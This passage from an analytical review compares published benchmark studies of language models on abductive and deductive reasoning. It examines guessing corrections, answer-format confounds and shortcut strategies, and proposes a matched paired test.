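| GPT-4 | Worked examples | 91.1 | 82.2 | +13.0 | 67.6 | 35.2 | −9.0 |
| ChatGPT | Zero-shot | 66.1 | 32.2 | +29.3 | 52.6 | 5.2 | +3.7 |
| ChatGPT | "Step by step" | 65.5 | 31.0 | +27.6 | 55.7 | 11.4 | +6.5 |
| ChatGPT | Worked examples | 67.1 | 34.2 | +12.4 | 54.8 | 9.6 | −8.6 |

Deduction scores are still higher than abduction scores in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both models score higher on abduction when the theory uses codes and the prompt includes worked examples. In that setting, GPT-4's deduction score falls from 67.6% to 35.2%, below its 44.2% on abduction.

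The reversal is weak evidence that abduction is easier with codes, because the worked examples were not equally good. Tang and colleagues wrote the abduction examples by hand but had ChatGPT write the reasoning for the deduction examples, and at least one of those misstates a fact. With codes, the examples lowered GPT-4's deduction score by 3.5 points and raised its abduction score by 13. With the best prompt for each task, GPT-4's deduction score after correction is 42.2%, close to its 44.2% on abduction. ChatGPT may show no reversal, since the appendix lists its abduction score as 9.8%.

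### What the correction leaves unequal

The formula assumes that a model either works out the answer or guesses at random, but partial information can raise scores considerably on true-or-false questions. Tang and colleagues made false statements by replacing one person in a true statement with a random one. If the new "aunt" is male, a model can reject the statement without tracing the family. Suppose every relation specifies the first person's sex, half of the false statements replace that person, and half of those replacements have the wrong sex. A program that answers "false" only when the sex is wrong would get every true statement and a quarter of the false ones right. It would score 62.5%, or 25% after correction, without checking who is whose parent.

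The abduction task gives no credit for partly correct answers. An answer with one rule and three facts has four parts. If a model has a 95% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right only 81% of the time.

The two tasks differ much less in the amount of searching they require. To confirm that Lisa is Bob's aunt, a careful reasoner has to find the same facts that would explain it, namely that Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother. Tang and colleagues' logic programs for the two tasks are nearly the same. The deduction program lists the paths between two people and checks which rules those paths satisfy, while the abduction program starts from the rule.

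The comparison is therefore largely between giving an answer and proving it. A similar gap appears within deduction alone. At depth five, PRover answered 99.3% of questions correctly but gave correct proofs for only 65.1%. Tang and colleagues would probably have found a similar gap if both tasks had been deductive.

### The same premises with two different questions

Abe and colleagues designed a much closer comparison. Each of their 216 abduction items has a deductive counterpart with the same two premises and the same three options. In one example, the premises are that all things sold at a shop are waterproof and that these shoes are waterproof. "These shoes are sold at the shop" would explain why the shoes are waterproof, but it does not follow from the premises, so the correct deductive answer is "neither". If the rule is instead that all waterproof things are sold at the shop, the statement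 follows but does not explain why the shoes are waterproof, so the correct abductive answer is "neither". In all eight logical patterns, "neither" is the correct answer to exactly one of the two questions.

| Model | Prompt | Deduction (%) | Abduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 72.2 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4 | Worked examples | 95.8 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Zero-shot | 53.2 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Worked examples | 84.7 | 75.5 |
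| Llama 3 8B | Zero-shot | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Worked examples | 49.5 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot | 33.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Worked examples | 46.3 | 29.6 |

Models score higher on deduction than on abduction in every comparison, and guessing gives 33% on both tasks, so correcting for guessing cannot change the order. But it does turn GPT-4's 28.7% into −6.9%. A negative value means that the model did worse than guessing, usually because it consistently followed a wrong method.

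One such method is to answer the deductive question. A model that deduced perfectly but mistook the abductive task for the deductive one would score at least 95.8% on deduction and 0% on abduction, because no item has the same correct answer in both tasks.

Another way to get answers right without reasoning is to copy negation. A program that picks the negative option whenever "no" or "not" appears in the premises, and the positive option otherwise, gets four of the eight deductive patterns right (50%) but only two of the abductive ones (25%). GPT-4 also tended to copy negation, choosing the negative option about 70% of the time in both tasks when the premises contained a negation. That option was correct for half of these items in deduction but only a sixth in abduction.

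Whether a rule fits common sense probably does not explain the difference between abduction and deduction, since it affected deduction too. Llama 3 70B, given worked examples, scored 90.9% on deduction when the rule fitted common sense and 72.7% when the rule contradicted it. Its abduction scores were almost equal in the two cases.

The result is still the best evidence here that abduction is harder than deduction for some models, because both tasks use the same material and answer format. But Abe and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning, and the models are old. Llama 3 70B's abduction score also came within 10 points of its deduction score after it was given eight examples, so at least part of the difficulty was understanding the task.

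### Abductive items that are really deductive

Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*, also kept the answer format constant. They built 256 templates in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with rules arranged in trees two to five levels deep. They filled each template with meaningless strings or with content from 12 subject areas. The possible answers are true, false and "N/A", and each is correct equally often. In deductive items, the model is given the truth values at the bottom of the tree and asked for the one at the top, while in abductive items it is given the top value and asked for one at the bottom.

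Most models did better on the deductive items. But the printed abductive items have certain answers. In one, land with significant uplift or powerful erosion has tall, steep mountains, and a certain area has no such mountains. The question is whether powerful erosion has shaped it. It has not, because the mountains would then exist. Logicians call this inference modus tollens, and it is deduction. A harder item works the same way in two steps:

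- If P is false, Q is true.
- If Q or R is true, S is true.
- S is false.

Q must be false, so P must be true.

If the area did have mountains, erosion and uplift would both be possible explanations. Under the rules of deduction, the answer about erosion would be "N/A", so a model that proposed erosion as a hypothesis would lose credit. The study is better evidence about reasoning backwards through rules than about explaining observations.

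Hua and colleagues examined 970 errors that GPT-4o made on the two easiest levels of both tasks, and attributed 25% of them to a weak grasp of the fact that "if P, then Q" implies "if not Q, then not P". Searching is unlikely to be the main problem, because only 4 of the 14 rules matter in the hardest printed abductive item, and a reasoner can follow them straight down from the given value.

### When abduction comes out ahead

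*Towards LogiGLUE* reports the opposite order, with abduction easiest, deduction next and induction hardest. It tested three general-purpose models without examples, asking them to reason before answering. Eight of the datasets were deductive, but only one, the AbductionRules items about people, was purely abductive. The paper therefore compares a varied collection of deductive datasets with a single artificial task in which the model supplies one missing condition.

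GPT-4's deductive scores also vary widely around the average, from 52.5% to 97.4%. The fairest match for AbductionRules is probably the deductive part of bAbI, a set of simple artificial puzzles that also requires a written answer.

| Model | Deduction, average of eight (%) | Deduction, bAbI only (%) | AbductionRules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.1 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2 | 87.8 | 68.2 |
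| Llama 2 7B | 51.3 | 69.1 | 52.5 |

(The averages come from the eight separate scores. The paper prints slightly lower ones for GPT-4 and Llama 2, 73.6% and 48.1%.)

When bAbI is the only deductive dataset in the comparison, GPT-4 does about equally well on abduction and deduction, and the other two models do much better on deduction. Several of the deductive datasets are true-or-false, so correcting for guessing would instead lower the deductive average and make abduction look even easier.

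The paper suggests that models are good at abduction because they were trained on so much text and can infer plausible causes. This is a poor explanation for a high score on AbductionRules, because the answer there is a condition in a stated rule and plausibility matters very little.

### Studies of claims, sentences and functions

Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on claim verification, in which a model judges a claim against evidence. They sorted items from three existing datasets into deductive and abductive ones. According to Salimi and colleagues' summary in *AbductionBench*, the models made more errors when the evidence was incomplete and they had to reason abductively. Both sets of items use the same task, which is an advantage over Tang and colleagues' comparison. But incomplete evidence would make a claim harder for anyone to judge, and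 people may disagree more about the correct verdict. A useful check would be to remove evidence from the deductive items one piece at a time and see how quickly the scores fall.

UniADILR, a dataset by Sheng and colleagues (2025), is well suited to comparing abduction with deduction because each of its two parts has deductive, inductive and abductive items. In *AbductionBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the gold answer on 76.0% of the abductive items from one part when it reasoned first, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 33.3%. Gemma 4 E4B fell from 40.0% to 2.7% when asked to reason first. Salimi and colleagues count this among the cases where written reasoning hurts hypothesis generation, but the drop could also be a formatting problem, since answers were scored by exact match. They ran no deductive items, so these scores don't show whether abduction or deduction is harder for current models.

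Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, compared following a rule with proposing one. They gave models five input–output pairs from a function such as 20x − 13 and asked for the output of a new input. GPT-4 Turbo was right 30% of the time from the pairs alone and 96% when the prompt stated the function. Having models propose the function first also helped, but proposing rules helped less reliably in other tasks. In an artificial language of color words, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 7B did better with their own, sometimes incorrect, rules than with the true ones. Liu and colleagues call following a rule deduction and proposing one abduction, though many researchers would call the second induction. Their results suggest that the two abilities can vary independently, so a high score on one does not reliably predict a high score on the other.

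### Pooling the studies

The survey by Salimi and colleagues combines results from Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues. Each data point is one combination of model, prompting or training method, and dataset. The median accuracy was 79.96% for deduction, 42.50% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. When the same model and method had scores for both deduction and abduction, in most pairs the abductive score was below 50% and the deductive score was higher.

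Guessing alone cannot explain this difference. Even if every deductive dataset had been true-or-false, correcting for guessing would leave the deductive median at about 60%, still well above 42.5%. But Xu and colleagues' deductive and abductive collections contain very different tasks. The deductive datasets include RuleTaker, which is true-or-false, while the abductive ones range from ART's choice between two hypotheses to free-form stories and ProofWriter's lists of missing facts.

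Answer format alone can produce a gap as large as the 37 points between the survey's medians for deduction and abduction. In *AbductionBench*, models averaged 84.5% when they chose between ART's hypotheses and 38.2% when they wrote their own, a gap of 46 points. Correcting the first score for guessing lowers it to 69.0% and the gap to 31 points. Part of the remaining gap may come from the judge model, which compares each written explanation with a single gold one.

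According to the survey, few experiments tested the same models on several kinds of reasoning under the same conditions. Its medians describe the published tests well enough, but they are a poor estimate of how much harder abduction is than deduction.

| Study | Deductive answer | Abductive answer | Higher score | Main difference besides the kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | True or false | Rule and facts | Deduction | Verdict against full proof |
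| Abe and colleagues | One of three options | One of three options | Deduction | Copying negation helps deduction |
| Hua and colleagues | True, false or N/A | True, false or N/A | Deduction | Printed "abduction" is modus tollens |
| *Towards LogiGLUE* | Mixed | One missing fact | Abduction | Eight datasets against one |
| Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues | Verdict on a claim | Verdict on a claim | Deduction | Incomplete evidence |

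Models still score higher on deduction than on abduction in the three studies that use the same answer format for both, so format does not fully explain the gap. But each study also has another difference between its deduction and abduction tests that could matter, and none tested a model from 2026.

### Left-to-right prediction or a harder search?

Tang and colleagues suggest that the design of GPT models favors deduction. These models predict each token from the ones before it, which resembles going from premises to a conclusion.

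The resemblance is superficial, because in both tasks the theory and the observation or statement are already in the prompt when the model starts its answer, so every word it writes can depend on all of them. A model can also write backward steps from left to right. For example, to explain why the cat is shy, it can name the rule that ends in "shy" and then look for that rule's conditions. *Towards LogiGLUE* cites work by Kazemi and colleagues (2022) in which language models did better at deduction when they worked backwards from the goal, which is the opposite of what the left-to-right explanation predicts. This explanation also cannot account for the size of the gap in Abe and colleagues' test. With worked examples, the gap was 67 points for GPT-4 and 9 for Llama 3 70B, although both predict text from left to right.

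Abduction often requires more searching than deduction, no matter who or what does it. A program can decide whether a statement follows from a theory by applying the rules until they produce no new facts. To find every missing fact by trial, it has to repeat this whole process for each candidate fact.

Tafjord and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their T5 models proved 98.7% of depth-one deductions correctly and found 98.5% of the missing facts at that depth. At depth four, the figures were 91.0% and 75.8%. The comparison is loose, because the scores measure different things and the abduction model had probably seen few deep items in training. But if T5 were generally worse at abduction than at deduction, the gap should have appeared at depth one as well.

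Recent results also suggest that room to search helps. *AbductionBench* reports that Gemma 4 E2B's score on NeuLR's missing-fact items rose from 28.0% to 62.0% when it reasoned before answering, and that seven of the eight language models improved. Written reasoning is still left-to-right prediction, so the order of prediction can't explain their lower scores without it.

The need for more searching best explains the results on missing-fact abduction. It explains less in Tang and colleagues' task, where the search is about the same in both directions, and in Hua and colleagues' printed items, where the search is short. Models may also have had less practice at reasoning backwards through a rule. Abe and colleagues similarly suggest that training data contains fewer abductive problems in this form.

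It is also unclear what would count as normal difficulty. Tang and colleagues assume that people find abduction harder than deduction, while Abe and colleagues expect people to find it easier because it is closer to everyday reasoning, but neither study tested people.

### A matched test

A better test would separate the effect of reasoning direction from the effect of search. It could use theories in which every rule has a single condition, and run each theory a second time with all its rules reversed, so that "if something is young, it is small" becomes "if something is small, it is young". Invented words would keep the reversed rules from sounding odd.

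Suppose a theory has four temperaments, one of which is shy. Each temperament follows from any one of three properties, and each of those follows from any one of three others, so nine starting properties lead to each temperament. The prompt lists four starting properties as allowed answers, one for each temperament, and "young" is the one that leads to "shy".

| Version | Given | Answer | Routes from the given fact |
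|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The cat is young | Shy, which follows | 1 |
| Abduction | The cat is shy | Young, which would explain it | 9 |
| Deduction, rules reversed | The cat is shy | Young, which follows | 9 |
| Abduction, rules reversed | The cat is young | Shy, which would explain it | 1 |

All four versions have a proof of depth two that uses the same pair of rules, and each has four possible answers. The model gives one property and the numbers of the two rules. Each item has exactly one gold proof, so proof accuracy works the same way for abduction and deduction. A random guess at the property is right 25% of the time, so a score for the property without the proof needs correcting for chance.

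A logic program should solve all four versions perfectly. If it doesn't, the items contain a mistake. The number of rules it tries roughly measures how much searching each item requires. Running a few shortcut programs, such as one that picks the allowed answer mentioned nearest to the given fact, would help check that no version is easier to solve with shortcuts.

The same person should write the worked examples for the abductive and deductive tasks, in the same style and with the same number of steps, and the model should have the same reasoning budget for both. The instructions should also explain what "would explain it" means, since a model that mistakes the abductive question for a deductive one may still be capable of abduction.

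Because the items come in pairs, the clearest result is how many pairs a model solves in only one direction. If it solves 60 of 400 pairs only as deduction and 30 only as abduction, its deduction score is 7.5 points higher, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A model that does worse wherever there are nine routes, in deduction as well as abduction, has trouble with search. If it does worse on abduction in both the original and the reversed theories, it has trouble with the direction of reasoning itself.
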